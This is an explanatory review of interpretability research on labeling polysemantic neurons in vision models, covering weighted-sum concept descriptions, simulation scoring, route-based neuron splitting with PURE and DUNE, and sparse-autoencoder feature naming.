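Oikarinen and Weng divided the activation range of neuron 136 in layer 4 of ResNet-50 into eight equal bands and plotted the classes of the images in each band. The upper bands contain snow and skiing, and the lower ones contain dogs and similar animals. The neuron's weighted sum based on ImageNet labels begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". The older labelers describe only the snow and skiing. Neuron 140 responds mostly to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different strengths.

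Oikarinen and Weng treat snow and dogs as two distinct roles, but they may not be fully separate. People often photograph huskies and other sled dogs in snow, so the neuron could be responding to the snow in some of the dog pictures. ImageNet's labels name the main object and rarely the background, so it is hard to tell from the label-based sum whether the neuron responded to the dog or the snow. Photographs of the same breeds indoors would be a good test.

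The choice of vocabulary can also change whether a neuron looks polysemantic. For another neuron in the same layer, the label-based sum consists mainly of coral reefs, coelenterates (animals such as jellyfish and corals) and digital clocks, which have little in common. The SigLIP version lists "fluorescent", "diving", "aquarium", "darkness" and "digital clock", which suggests the neuron may respond to things glowing in the dark.

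A third neuron is harder to explain because both versions of its sum combine crustaceans with wind instruments. CLIP-Dissect labels it "lobster" and MILAN labels it "human hands". Hands might be the connection if the photographs show people holding the lobsters and flutes, but neither sum includes hands.

### Predicting activations from the description

Oikarinen and Weng tested the sums by simulation, which means predicting a neuron's activations on new images from its description alone. Bills and colleagues introduced this test for language models in 2023, using GPT-4 both to write each description and to predict activations from it. For images, the predicted activation is

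*s*(*x*) = ∑ *wᵢ* p(*cᵢ* | *x*)

where p(*cᵢ* | *x*) is the probability that image *x* shows concept *cᵢ*. A second, larger SigLIP model estimates these probabilities. A one-phrase label is a sum with a single term.

Using a different model for the predictions is a sensible precaution, because a model that did both jobs could misinterpret a word the same way each time, and a wrong description would still score well. However, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies sparse-autoencoder features, uses the language model Gemma for both jobs.

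The SigLIP simulator predicts one number per image, so it can't show whether a description gets the location right. Xu and colleagues wanted a prediction for each patch of an image, but GPT-4o couldn't locate objects precisely enough, so they built a separate pipeline.

Simulation produces two scores. The first is the correlation between predicted and real activations on 10,000 images that played no part in the fitting. The second, the ablation score, puts the predicted activations into the network in place of the real ones:

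α = 1 − (∑ |*L*(predicted) − *L*(real)|) / (∑ |*L*(average) − *L*(real)|)

Here *L* is the network's loss on an image when the neuron's activation is its predicted, real or average value. A perfect description scores 1, and one no more useful than the neuron's average activation scores 0.

| ResNet-50 neurons | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Sum, ImageNet labels | Sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
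| Layer 1, correlation | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Layer 2, correlation | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Layer 3, correlation | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Layer 4, correlation | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Layer 4, ablation score | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.073 |

The sums do better than single labels in every layer, and the SigLIP version doubles CLIP-Dissect's correlation in layer 4. But a correlation of 0.38 means the sum accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. The sums do even worse on the ablation score, since replacing a neuron's activations with the predicted ones disturbs the network's losses only 7% less than using the neuron's average activation on every image.

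Scores vary a lot between networks and between neurons. In the last block of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the SigLIP sums averaged 0.35. Some neurons in the network's hidden layers scored above 0.9, which never happened in the convolutional networks. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the remaining error comes from neurons that have no simple description. Weak simulators and incomplete sums may also contribute, and the scores can't separate these causes.

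### More concepts or more of the activation range?

The weighted sums differ from older labels in that they use more concepts and are fitted to the whole activation range. In their later study with human raters, Oikarinen and colleagues also scored sums cut down to one concept, which helps separate the effects of these two differences. The table combines those results with the scores for full sums.

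| Description | ResNet-50, layer 4 | ViT-B/16, last block |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| One concept, ImageNet labels | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| One concept, SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| Full sum, ImageNet labels | 0.292 | 0.324 |
| Full sum, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.349 |

On ResNet-50, most of the gain comes from extra concepts. Switching from CLIP-Dissect to one SigLIP concept adds 0.05 to the score, and going from one concept to an average of 4.7 adds another 0.14. Using all the activations may explain little of the 0.05, because one concept chosen from ImageNet's labels was also chosen using all of them and scored slightly lower than CLIP-Dissect. The 0.05 could instead come from SigLIP being a better image-text model than CLIP, since replacing SigLIP with CLIP when fitting the full sums lowered their score by 0.05, from 0.377 to 0.324.

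The vision transformer shows the opposite pattern. A single concept from ImageNet's labels, chosen without SigLIP, already beats CLIP-Dissect by 0.085, and extra concepts add only about 0.05. The full sums average fewer than two concepts here, so fitting the whole range seems to matter more than adding concepts.

Extra concepts help most when the method chooses them to predict activations. On ResNet-50, INVERT, a labeler that builds logical formulas from ImageNet's labels, scored 0.187 with one concept and 0.234 with several. Weighted sums using the same kind of labels rose from 0.179 to 0.292. On the vision transformer, INVERT's longer formulas scored lower than its single concepts.

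Some of the SigLIP version's advantage comes from using related models to write and test the descriptions. When Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP as the simulator, the SigLIP version's correlation on ResNet-50 fell from 0.377 to 0.296, while CLIP-Dissect's fell less, from 0.187 to 0.173, but was still clearly lower. Human raters also preferred the single SigLIP concept to CLIP-Dissect's label, with correlations averaging 0.195 and 0.160 respectively across the two networks. But they didn't rate sums of several concepts, so most of the gain on ResNet-50 is supported only by automated scoring.

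As with concept atoms, the number of concepts in a sum doesn't equal the number of meanings the neuron has. In the vision transformers, many neurons have short sums because they respond to one thing, while others have short sums because no concept predicts them well enough to add.

### Concepts that lower the activation

A complete description should include what suppresses a neuron as well as what activates it. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. A network can build such a neuron from a negative connection to a detector for that concept and something that activates the neuron when the concept is absent. In one example, a network's confidence in the label "Irish setter" rises when the snouts of other breeds are absent.

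Weighted sums can easily miss concepts that suppress a neuron. ResNet-50 sets negative activations to zero before the method records them, so, as Hesse and colleagues point out, a concept that suppresses the neuron looks the same as one that has no effect. If dogs suppress the cat-and-car neuron, a photograph of a dog alone gives an activation of 0, and so does a photograph of a chair. Only images with both a dog and a cat or car could reveal the difference in the recorded activations. The greedy search makes suppressing concepts harder to find because it tries the concepts with the highest weights first, and suppressing concepts would have negative weights.

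Hesse and colleagues suggest searching for the input that minimizes the neuron's value, measured before the network sets negative values to zero. Fitting weighted sums to these earlier values would also help, since "dog" could then have a negative weight.

### One direction and several texts in CLIP

Oikarinen and Weng's sums describe what activates a neuron. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) instead uses sums of texts to describe a neuron's effect on the output. CLIP suits this approach because its outputs for images and texts are vectors in the same space.

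A neuron's effect on CLIP's output is hard to measure. The neurons' direct contribution is nearly the same for every image, and switching one off reveals little because other neurons compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues instead calculated the second-order effect, which passes through later attention layers. The neuron adds something to the numbers that the network carries for each patch. Later attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information, then copy from the patches to an extra set of numbers from which CLIP computes its output. The effect on an image is a sum over patches and later heads of

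(activation at the patch × attention paid to the patch) × (a fixed direction for the head)

The image determines only the first part. The directions come from the network's weights, so the neuron pushes the output along the same few directions for every image.

In ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP with 12 layers, these effects are largest in layers 8 to 10. Each neuron's effect is significant on fewer than 2% of images. On all the other images, replacing the effects of every neuron in a layer with their averages barely changed classification accuracy. Doing this only on the 100 images where each neuron's effect was largest lowered accuracy considerably.

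This seems to contradict the ResNet-50 result, where the top 2% of images accounted for only about 10% of a neuron's impact. Differences in measurement probably explain part of the gap. Replacing an effect with its average ignores any constant contribution, while setting an activation to zero counts it. Gandelsman and colleagues also ranked images by effect size instead of activation, and measured only accuracy, which often stays the same when the loss changes slightly. The networks differ too, so these two studies don't show how concentrated a typical vision neuron's effect is.

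The second-order effect of a neuron is also close to a single direction. In layer 9, the main direction accounts for 48.2% of the variation in the effect, compared with 11.0% for the change measured after switching a neuron off. Keeping only the main direction and a constant discards about half of the variation but barely changed classification accuracy.

Gandelsman and colleagues then approximated this direction, *r*, by a weighted sum of text vectors:

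*r* ≈ ∑ γⱼ *t*ⱼ

An algorithm picks the texts from a large pool of either common English words or image descriptions written by ChatGPT. For neuron 2914, the top words are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the top descriptions include a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a bullmastiff's neck folds. The paper gives ships and cars as an example of unrelated concepts that share a neuron.

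For neuron 2914, luxury could connect the yacht, the limousine and perhaps the suit. Comparing the neuron's responses to fishing boats and old pickup trucks with its responses to mansions and jewelry would show whether it responds to vehicles or luxury. Neither would explain the bullmastiff.

The texts do contain information about how CLIP behaves. The team took words from the neurons that most affect the choice between two classes, and used them to generate pictures meant to fool CLIP. Out of 100 pictures of dogs, CLIP classified 22.7 on average as deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, between 5 and 8 pictures out of 100 fooled CLIP. The words came from 100 neurons together, so this is only indirect evidence that any one neuron's list is correct.

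Those lists are much longer than a label. Classification accuracy approached its original level only when each neuron had 128 texts. The algorithm chooses from tens of thousands of texts and may include many only because they improve the approximation, so a text in the list doesn't necessarily name something the neuron responds to. Running the algorithm on random directions would help test this by showing whether it takes more texts to approximate them than to approximate neurons.

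The lists can also conflict. The words for neuron 974 include "runners" and "races" with positive weights, while its descriptions include "Photograph taken during a race" with a negative weight. The main direction of a set of vectors has no natural sign, so the signs in one list may be reversed. Someone reading only one list wouldn't know whether the neuron pushes the output toward races or away from them.

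If a neuron pushes the output toward both "yacht" and "cabriolet", it does so even when the picture shows only a car. "Yacht or cabriolet" can therefore describe the inputs that activate the neuron, but a description of its effect on the output has to include both classes together.

A single label would describe the effect well if its text vector pointed in nearly the same direction as *r*. "Luxury vehicle" might be such a label for neuron 2914, and its vector can be compared with *r* directly. But the label could still be wrong about which inputs activate the neuron if fishing boats activated it as strongly as yachts.

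## Can a neuron's activations be separated into distinct meanings?

Neuron 1929 in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, identified in *PURE*, responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. One way to label such a neuron is to sort its inputs into groups first. PRISM groups them by content, while the methods below group them by what happens inside the network, so the groups might reflect how the network works.

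### Grouping images by the whole layer's activations

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, compare what all the neurons in a layer do on the images that activate one of them. They used a late layer of InceptionV3, an image classifier, with 2,048 neurons:

1. They average each neuron's activation map, which gives every image a list of 2,048 numbers.
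2. They take the 100 images that most activate the neuron they are studying.
3. They merge images with similar lists into clusters, and stop when the remaining clusters are further apart than a chosen threshold. This sets the number of clusters.
4. They run k-means with that number, remove outliers and discard any cluster with fewer than five images.
5. They average the lists in each cluster and scale the result to length 1. This gives a concept vector, which is a direction in the layer's activation space.

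For neuron 35, this produced one vector for apples and one for sports scenes. A third cluster, of three images with a net-like pattern, was too small to keep. Only 52 of the neuron's top 100 images remained after the clean-up, so the two vectors leave out the other 48.

Eight people then looked at the images that lie furthest along the concept vectors from the first eight neurons. They spotted an intruder among the images every time and agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. This is good small-scale evidence that the vectors represent coherent concepts. It doesn't show that the labels describe the neurons, because an image can lie far along the apple vector while neuron 35 is barely active.

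Each vector describes activity across the whole layer. If we applied the method to neuron 1929, the lipstick vector would include the activity of every neuron that responds to lips, skin or packaging. Neuron 1929's activations would determine which images are averaged, but the neuron would supply only one of the vector's 2,048 numbers. Starting from a different neuron that responds to lipstick could give almost the same vector. O'Mahony and colleagues found that the images in a cluster are much more similar to their concept vector than to the neuron's own direction, but we should expect this because the vector is the average of those images.

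### Grouping images by what caused the activation

PURE starts from the hypothesis that a polysemantic neuron is a place where several circuits meet. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that together perform one task, such as detecting lipstick. PURE looks for these circuits in four steps:

1. It takes the neuron's top 100 images.
2. For each image, it estimates how much every neuron in the layer below contributed to the activation.
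3. It uses k-means to divide the images into groups with similar contributions, usually two groups.
4. It treats the center of each group as a "virtual neuron", and assigns any new image to the nearest center.

The virtual neurons don't change the network. They are only a rule for sorting the original neuron's activations. The contribution of lower neuron *i* to neuron *k* is

*Rᵢ* = *Aᵢ* × ∂*A*ₖ / ∂*Aᵢ*

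where *A* is a neuron's activation. The second factor is how much *A*ₖ changes when *Aᵢ* changes slightly. If *k* is active and takes its input directly from the layer below, this factor is the weight between the two neurons.

An invented example shows why contributions can work better than activations. Suppose neuron 1929 takes input from a glossy-tube detector with a weight of 2, a bristle detector with a weight of 2, and a skin detector with a weight of 0.

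| Image | Activations (gloss, bristles, skin) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick on a table | 4, 0, 0 | 8, 0, 0 |
| Lipstick in a hand | 4, 0, 6 | 8, 0, 0 |
| Boar | 0, 4, 0 | 0, 8, 0 |

Measured by activations, the image of the lipstick on the table is closer to the image of the boar (a distance of 5.7) than to the image of the lipstick in the hand (a distance of 6). The two lipstick images have identical contributions, because neuron 1929 does not respond to skin. *PURE* describes a real case in neuron 1028, which responds to vegetation on the horizon. Airplanes and boats elsewhere in the picture disrupt clustering by activations.

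To compare the two approaches, the team cropped each top image to the part relevant to the neuron and measured the distances between crops with CLIP. In three ResNets, PURE separated the crops better than clustering by activations did, and nearly as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a separate image model. The same pattern held with three, four and five groups.

CLIP is not a neutral measure, though. Neuron 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, including toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, so it would penalize a method that correctly kept them together. The team did not use human raters, and a person could make the same mistake as CLIP. *PURE* interprets neuron 1506 as responding to white spots, on dark round objects or on birds' wings. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number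 in Large Language Models*, describe the same neuron as responding to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Their description makes the neuron sound much more polysemantic.

### Neuron embeddings

Alex Foote's *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* uses almost the same idea for language models:

1. Collect up to 100 inputs that activate the neuron to at least 75% of its maximum.
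2. For each one, multiply every number the neuron receives by the neuron's weight for that number. The resulting list is the neuron embedding.
3. Compute the distance between each pair of embeddings as 1 minus their cosine similarity.
4. Merge similar inputs into clusters until the clusters are more than 0.5 apart.

The numbers in an embedding sum to the neuron's activation before any bias and the activation function are applied. For an active neuron that takes its input directly from the layer below, the embedding is the same as PURE's list of contributions. The two methods differ mainly in which inputs they collect and how they form clusters.

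Foote tested the clustering on GPT-2 small, using 10,000 texts. With neuron embeddings, the median distance within clusters was 0.21 and the distance between clusters was 0.73, compared with 0.31 and 0.63 for the neuron's unweighted inputs. These figures are weak evidence that neuron embeddings produce more accurate groups, because each method measures distance in its own space. Multiplying by the weights shrinks any variation that the neuron doesn't respond to, which could make clusters tighter whether or not they match real meanings.

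The individual examples are more useful. In one, clustering separated a neuron's common meaning from a rare one that would otherwise be easy to miss, since the common meaning had almost 50 times as many inputs. We don't know how well the clustering works on vision neurons, because Foote used images (handwritten digits) only in a separate experiment on training sparse autoencoders.

### Do different routes mean different concepts?

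If lipstick and boars activate neuron 1929 through different lower neurons, the labels "lipstick" and "boar" describe two mechanisms in the network. This is better evidence for two labels than a visual difference between the images. We could also sort dog photographs into big dogs and small dogs, but if the same lower neurons drive the activation in both groups, we would learn nothing about how the network works.

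If the routes correspond to distinct meanings, a new photograph of lipstick should activate the neuron mainly through the lipstick route. Researchers could test this by assigning new images to PURE's two virtual neurons without looking at the images, then checking how many in each group fit that group's label. *PURE* explains how to assign new images but doesn't report this test.

However, a single concept can have several routes too. InceptionV1 has a dog-head neuron that combines left-facing and right-facing heads. Olah and colleagues traced the two directions through mirrored pathways that span three layers and inhibit each other at every step. PURE would probably find two groups for this neuron, one for each direction, though they might overlap a little because some connections bypass the two pathways. The routes would be real, but most people would still say that the neuron detects dog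 heads.

We can often tell these cases apart by labeling the lower neurons on each route. For the dog-head neuron, both routes contain dog-head detectors, so "dog head, facing left or right" describes both the mechanism and the concept. If neuron 1929's routes contain detectors for glossy tubes and for bristly fur, a single label would not describe the mechanism. Someone still has to judge which lower neurons are related, and those neurons may be polysemantic themselves.

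Images that fall between the two groups could also help. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to generate dog heads at different angles. If the neuron stays active as the head turns from left to right, that supports the view that it detects one concept by two routes. No similar series of natural images connects a lipstick to a boar.

Two meanings can also reach a neuron through the same lower-layer neurons, in which case PURE can't separate them. If a neuron in the layer below already responded to lipstick and boars, and neuron 1929 mostly copied it, the contributions would look the same for both kinds of image. PURE looks only one layer down and leaves clustering on full circuits to future work. This limit also weakens the case for calling neuron 271 a triangle detector. Windmills and dogs' ears have similar contributions, but the network may have combined them in an earlier layer.

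### Building the separate neurons

Cutting one route and leaving the other in place gives stronger evidence that the two are separate. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) did this in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They looked for neurons that matter to at least two ImageNet classes and averaged the contributions from the layer below over each class's training images. If the averages for two classes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, they counted the neuron as polysemantic. They then replaced it with two copies and deleted from each the connections that mainly served the other class. A third copy corrected for connections that the first two shared, so the network's output stayed the same.

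One of these neurons responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. After the split, one copy responded to clocks about as strongly as the original had and barely responded to cauliflowers, while the other copy did the reverse. The table gives the averages for all the neurons the team counted as polysemantic, measured on images not used for the split.

| Activation compared with the original neuron | Images of class 1 | Images of class 2 |
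|---|---|---|
| Copy for class 1 | 114% | −21% |
| Copy for class 2 | −9% | 125% |

The routes are therefore separable in practice, at least for the pairs of classes that passed the filter. The method would probably handle dog heads sensibly too, because photographs of most breeds include heads facing both ways, so the averages for two breeds should be similar. But the method needs class labels and can't find two meanings within one class.

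In DUNE, Bağcı and colleagues split neurons without class labels. They cluster the contributions, create one subunit per cluster, and divide the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits. A weight that matters mainly to one cluster goes to that cluster's subunit, and the subunits share the rest equally. For neuron 1929, the weight from the gloss detector would go to the lipstick subunit and the weight from the bristle detector to the boar subunit. The subunits' values always add up to the original neuron's value, so the network's behavior doesn't change.

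They also tested whether a single concept can predict a subunit's activation on new images. In DINOv2, the correlation averaged 0.34 for subunits and 0.10 for the original neurons. Subunits made by dividing the weights at random did much worse, so having more units doesn't explain the gain. Directions made by clustering the layer's activations, as O'Mahony and colleagues do, also did much worse on this test. This is the best evidence here that grouping by cause makes labels more accurate, although a correlation of 0.34 still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

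However, a label for a subunit isn't quite a label for some of the neuron's activations, because subunits can have negative values that cancel out positive ones. If a lipstick subunit is at 3 and a boar subunit is at −3, "lipstick" would be correct for the first subunit even though the neuron is inactive.

Splitting a neuron into subunits separates only the causes of its activation, and later layers still receive only the subunits' sum. Bağcı and colleagues found that subunits allow more precise changes to a model's behavior. When they suppressed the subunits linked to an object such as a cake, an image-captioning model tended to leave out the cake and keep more of the other objects than when they suppressed whole neurons. This works because the suppression mostly affects images that activate the neuron through its cake subunits, so it doesn't mean that later layers use the neuron's meanings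 differently.

### The number of groups and the weaker activations

Like the counts of polysemantic neurons, these results depend on where researchers draw the line between concepts. O'Mahony and colleagues' neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes. A distance threshold between about 14 and 17 divides its activations into two concepts, one for coral and similar scenes and one for scuba divers, while a higher threshold leaves them as one. The researchers present this as an advantage because users can choose how finely to divide concepts. The clock-and-cauliflower neuron's two classes had a similarity of 0.47, so a cutoff of 0.45 instead of 0.5 would have made them one concept too.

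PURE's fixed number of groups has the same drawbacks as PRISM's. Neuron 141, one of five that the team picked at random, seems to have three meanings, and two groups didn't separate them well. DUNE's clustering algorithm can leave a neuron unsplit, but in one setup it split 673 of the 768 neurons in a DINOv2 layer. That result may reflect the number of routes that lead to a typical neuron more than the number of meanings it has.

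The groups also depend on which activations the method includes. If boars activate neuron 1929 to only 70% of its maximum, the 75% cutoff for neuron embeddings would exclude all of them. A method can also miss a rare meaning that activates the neuron strongly. If one meaning is 50 times as common as the other, a sample of 100 images would contain about two examples of the rarer one, and O'Mahony and colleagues' method would discard them because the cluster is too small. PURE would keep them, but with only two groups, k-means might well split the common meaning and group the two rare images with one of the halves.

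DUNE covers much more of the activation range. For the published DINOv2 examples, it clustered each neuron's 400,000 strongest activations, roughly the top sixth of the image patches sampled. The clusters provide no direct evidence about the other five-sixths, where the subunits are still active and their labels may not apply.

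## How do sparse autoencoders replace neurons with features, and how are the features named?

Splitting neurons one at a time doesn't help much when a network spreads each concept over dozens of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead rewrites a whole layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Each number is the activation of one feature. Researchers hope that each feature responds to a single concept, so that one phrase can describe it, but training doesn't guarantee this.

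### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations *x* into feature activations *f*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs on vision transformers, with one *x* for each image patch:

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *a*)

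*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

Here *E* and *D* are tables of weights, *a* and *b* are lists of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has one row of *E*, which determines when the feature is active. It also has one column of *D*, its direction, which is what the feature adds to the rebuilt activations *x̂*. Training adjusts all four to minimize

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ ∑ *fᵢ*

Training uses no labels and minimizes a loss with two terms. The first penalizes errors in reconstructing the activations. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the feature activations, so it favors representing each patch with few features.

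An SAE usually has far more features than the layer has neurons, so concepts in superposition can each get their own feature. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) uses 8,192 features for a layer of 768 neurons. But *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) points out that sparsity doesn't guarantee that a feature will match a concept people recognize.

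### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and represents three concepts as directions: cat (0.8, 0.6), car (0.8, −0.6) and text (−1, 0). Neuron 1 has an activation of 0.8 for both a cat and a car, so it is polysemantic.

A cat feature can take the dot product of the activations with the cat direction, subtract 0.3 and set negative results to zero. For a cat, the dot product is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, so the feature's activation is 0.7. The dot product is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 for a car and −0.8 for text, so the feature's activation is 0 for both. The car and text features work in the same way.

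| Image | Neurons 1 and 2 | Cat feature | Car feature | Text feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.8, −0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Text | −1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Car, twice as strong | 1.6, −1.2 | 0.26 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 1.6, 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cat and text | −0.2, 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 0.3 removes the overlap of 0.28 between cats and cars, but a car at twice the strength has an overlap of 0.56, so it also activates the cat feature. The error is worse for the captioned cat, because the text almost cancels the cat's effect on neuron 1 and no feature is active, even though the image contains two of the three concepts. Many cat photos have captions, so such errors could be common.

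Training can repair some of this, because the weights that compute a feature's strength don't have to match the feature's own direction. A cat feature that adds neuron 1 to twice neuron 2 and subtracts 0.5 is active in exactly the rows that have a cat. Its strength is still unreliable, since the same cat gives 1.5 alone and 0.5 with a caption.

### How the variants keep features sparse

An SAE can lower its L1 penalty by using fewer features or by weakening their activations, but weaker activations make the reconstruction less accurate. If the cat feature's activation drops from 1 to 0.7, for example, it reconstructs (0.56, 0.42) instead of (0.8, 0.6).

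A TopK SAE keeps the *K* largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. It has no sparsity penalty, so it trains only on the rebuilding error. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), a language-model study that uses this version, describes it as easier to train than the ReLU version and better at rebuilding activations.

TopK allows a patch of empty sky as many features as a patch of a crowded street. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes keeping the *n* × *k* largest activations across a batch of *n* inputs, so *k* is the average number per input and a complicated patch can use more than *k*. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one image no longer depends on the others in its batch.

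Matryoshka SAEs, which *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces, put the features in order and are combined with one of the sparsity rules above. The loss adds up several rebuilding errors,

∑ⱼ ‖*x* − *x̂*(*l*ⱼ)‖²

where *x̂*(*l*ⱼ) is what the decoder rebuilds from the first *l*ⱼ features alone. The earliest features have to do a passable job by themselves, which pushes them toward general concepts such as "dog". Later features can add details such as the breed.

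Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, combined Matryoshka training with BatchTopK to train an SAE on patch activations from a CLIP model. The SAE has 8,192 features in six groups, with only about 65 in the first, and an average of 12 are active on each patch. The features account for about 73% of the variation in the patch activations, so even perfect labels for all of them would leave the other 27% undescribed.

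The team also compared the variants on images where people had outlined object parts. For each part, they found the feature whose active region best overlapped with it across images. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the L1 version averaged 2.8, TopK 14.3, BatchTopK 14.6 and the Matryoshka version 15.4. Allowing 128 active features per patch instead of 12 lowered the Matryoshka score only to 13.1, so the L1 version probably didn't score low just because it had more active features. How the SAE enforces sparsity seems to matter much more here than whether it has nested groups.

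### Naming features from images

Researchers can name a feature as they would a neuron, by looking at what activates it most. In the tool Stevens and colleagues built, a user highlights patches of an image. The tool adds up each feature's activations over those patches, picks the features with the highest totals and finds other images that activate them.

One feature from CLIP was active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The team called it a "Brazil" feature, and the last two images helped distinguish that label from "South America". Another feature was active on car accidents, plane crashes, cartoon crashes and damaged metal. Names for such features are more abstract than most neuron labels.

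The team then looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2, which learns from images without text. They found a feature that was active on the Brazilian pictures, but its top ImageNet images showed lamps. They reasonably concluded that it doesn't reliably detect Brazilian symbols. Features therefore need the same checks as neurons, since someone who had started from the top images would have labeled this one "lamp" and missed its response to Brazil.

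Sharma named features of an aircraft classifier by looking at the 50 image patches that activated each feature most strongly, and he calls the names approximate. One feature responds mainly to the fairings under the wings (the covers over the flap mechanism), but also to various parts of the fuselage. None of the eight features he studied in detail responded to only a single, clearly defined aircraft part.

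He also tested whether these features affect the classifier. Blurring the area around a feature's top patch changed the predicted aircraft type in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area. Setting the feature to zero across the whole image never changed the prediction. The names therefore refer to parts of the image that affect the prediction, but each feature alone contributes little to it.

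### Naming features from their directions

Features from CLIP's output can get names without anyone looking at an image, because a feature's direction lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share. Rao and colleagues compare the direction *d* with CLIP's vectors for the same 20,000 common English words that CLIP-Dissect uses, and choose the closest:

name = the word *v* with the highest cos(*d*, *T*(*v*))

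where *T*(*v*) is the text vector. The names they show include "turquoise", "fog" and "asleep", and the top images for "asleep" include several species.

Low similarity also gives some indication that a name is bad. People who were shown each feature's top images found them least consistent for the features with the lowest similarity. Some bad names result from gaps in the vocabulary. Two features were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave each feature its own name. When the vocabulary had no word for bridges, the method chose "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with famous bridges of those types.

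The method needs an embedding space shared by images and text, so it can't be applied directly to DINOv2 or an ordinary image classifier. The name also describes what the feature adds to CLIP's output, so it might not match the images that activate the feature.

### Using related features to choose a name

Wittenmayer and colleagues apply the same idea to patches, so each name refers to a region of the image. Their features are close to language because CLIP's activations are, although the SAE trains without text.

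Matching directions to words worked well for the general features but failed for the specific ones. In a Matryoshka SAE, a later feature often contains only the details that earlier features leave out. For example, one feature responded to baked potatoes, but its direction was closest to the word "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. An earlier feature for potatoes supplied the rest of the meaning.

The team's solution has two steps:

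1. They look for pairs in which a general feature (the parent) is active on at least 75% of the patches that activate a specific one (the child), with more weight on patches that activate the child strongly.
2. They add the parents' directions and the decoder's constant *b* to the child's direction before looking for the closest text.

Adding "potatoes" changed the name to "baked potato". The team also used a much larger vocabulary that included phrases and compared each word as a noun, a verb and an adjective.

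To compare naming methods, they took the ten strongest features on each test image and asked GPT-5-mini whether the named things were present. Their names were right 42.8 percentage points more often than names drawn at random from their own list. For Discover-then-Name, the gain was 20.4 points. This is good evidence that the names are useful for describing pictures, but a broad name such as "food" could be right about a picture without describing the feature well.

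Wittenmayer and colleagues list four kinds of naming failure:

- **Near-misses:** the name is related but inaccurate, such as "accessory fruit" or "baking dish".
- **Spurious correlations:** presumably, the feature gets the name of something that only tends to appear alongside what it responds to.
- **Lexical gaps:** a shape or texture has no common name, so the feature gets the name of an object that looks similar, such as "pigs knuckles".
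- **Missing vocabulary:** a suitable name exists but isn't on the list.

Several features related to sun loungers also got names that were too general. A larger vocabulary would fix only the last of the four kinds for certain. InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors have the same problem of lexical gaps. This method also gives each feature only one name.

### Splitting: one concept, several features

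In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small SAE is divided among several in an SAE with more features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words that start with a capital "L" and another for words that start with a small "l". They detect splitting by checking whether a classifier for the whole concept improves noticeably when it can use one more feature.

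The two bridge features look like a visual example of splitting. Sharma found another possible example, with separate features for the windows of business jets and airliners. Neither study calls this splitting or checks whether a smaller SAE would have a single feature for the concept, so these are only likely cases.

Splitting isn't necessarily a problem for labels. "Suspension bridge" can be a good label for one of the bridge features. Labeling that feature "bridge" would give high recall but low precision, because many bridges don't activate it. But as with clusters, how finely a concept is divided depends on a setting the researcher chooses, here the dictionary size. *Tree SAE* (2026) adds that an SAE can learn the specific features without learning the general one, which would leave no feature for "bridge".

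### Absorption: a general feature with gaps

Suppose an SAE has a feature for dogs and another for dalmatians. A dalmatian should activate both, but in feature absorption it activates only the dalmatian feature, so the dog feature responds to every dog except dalmatians.

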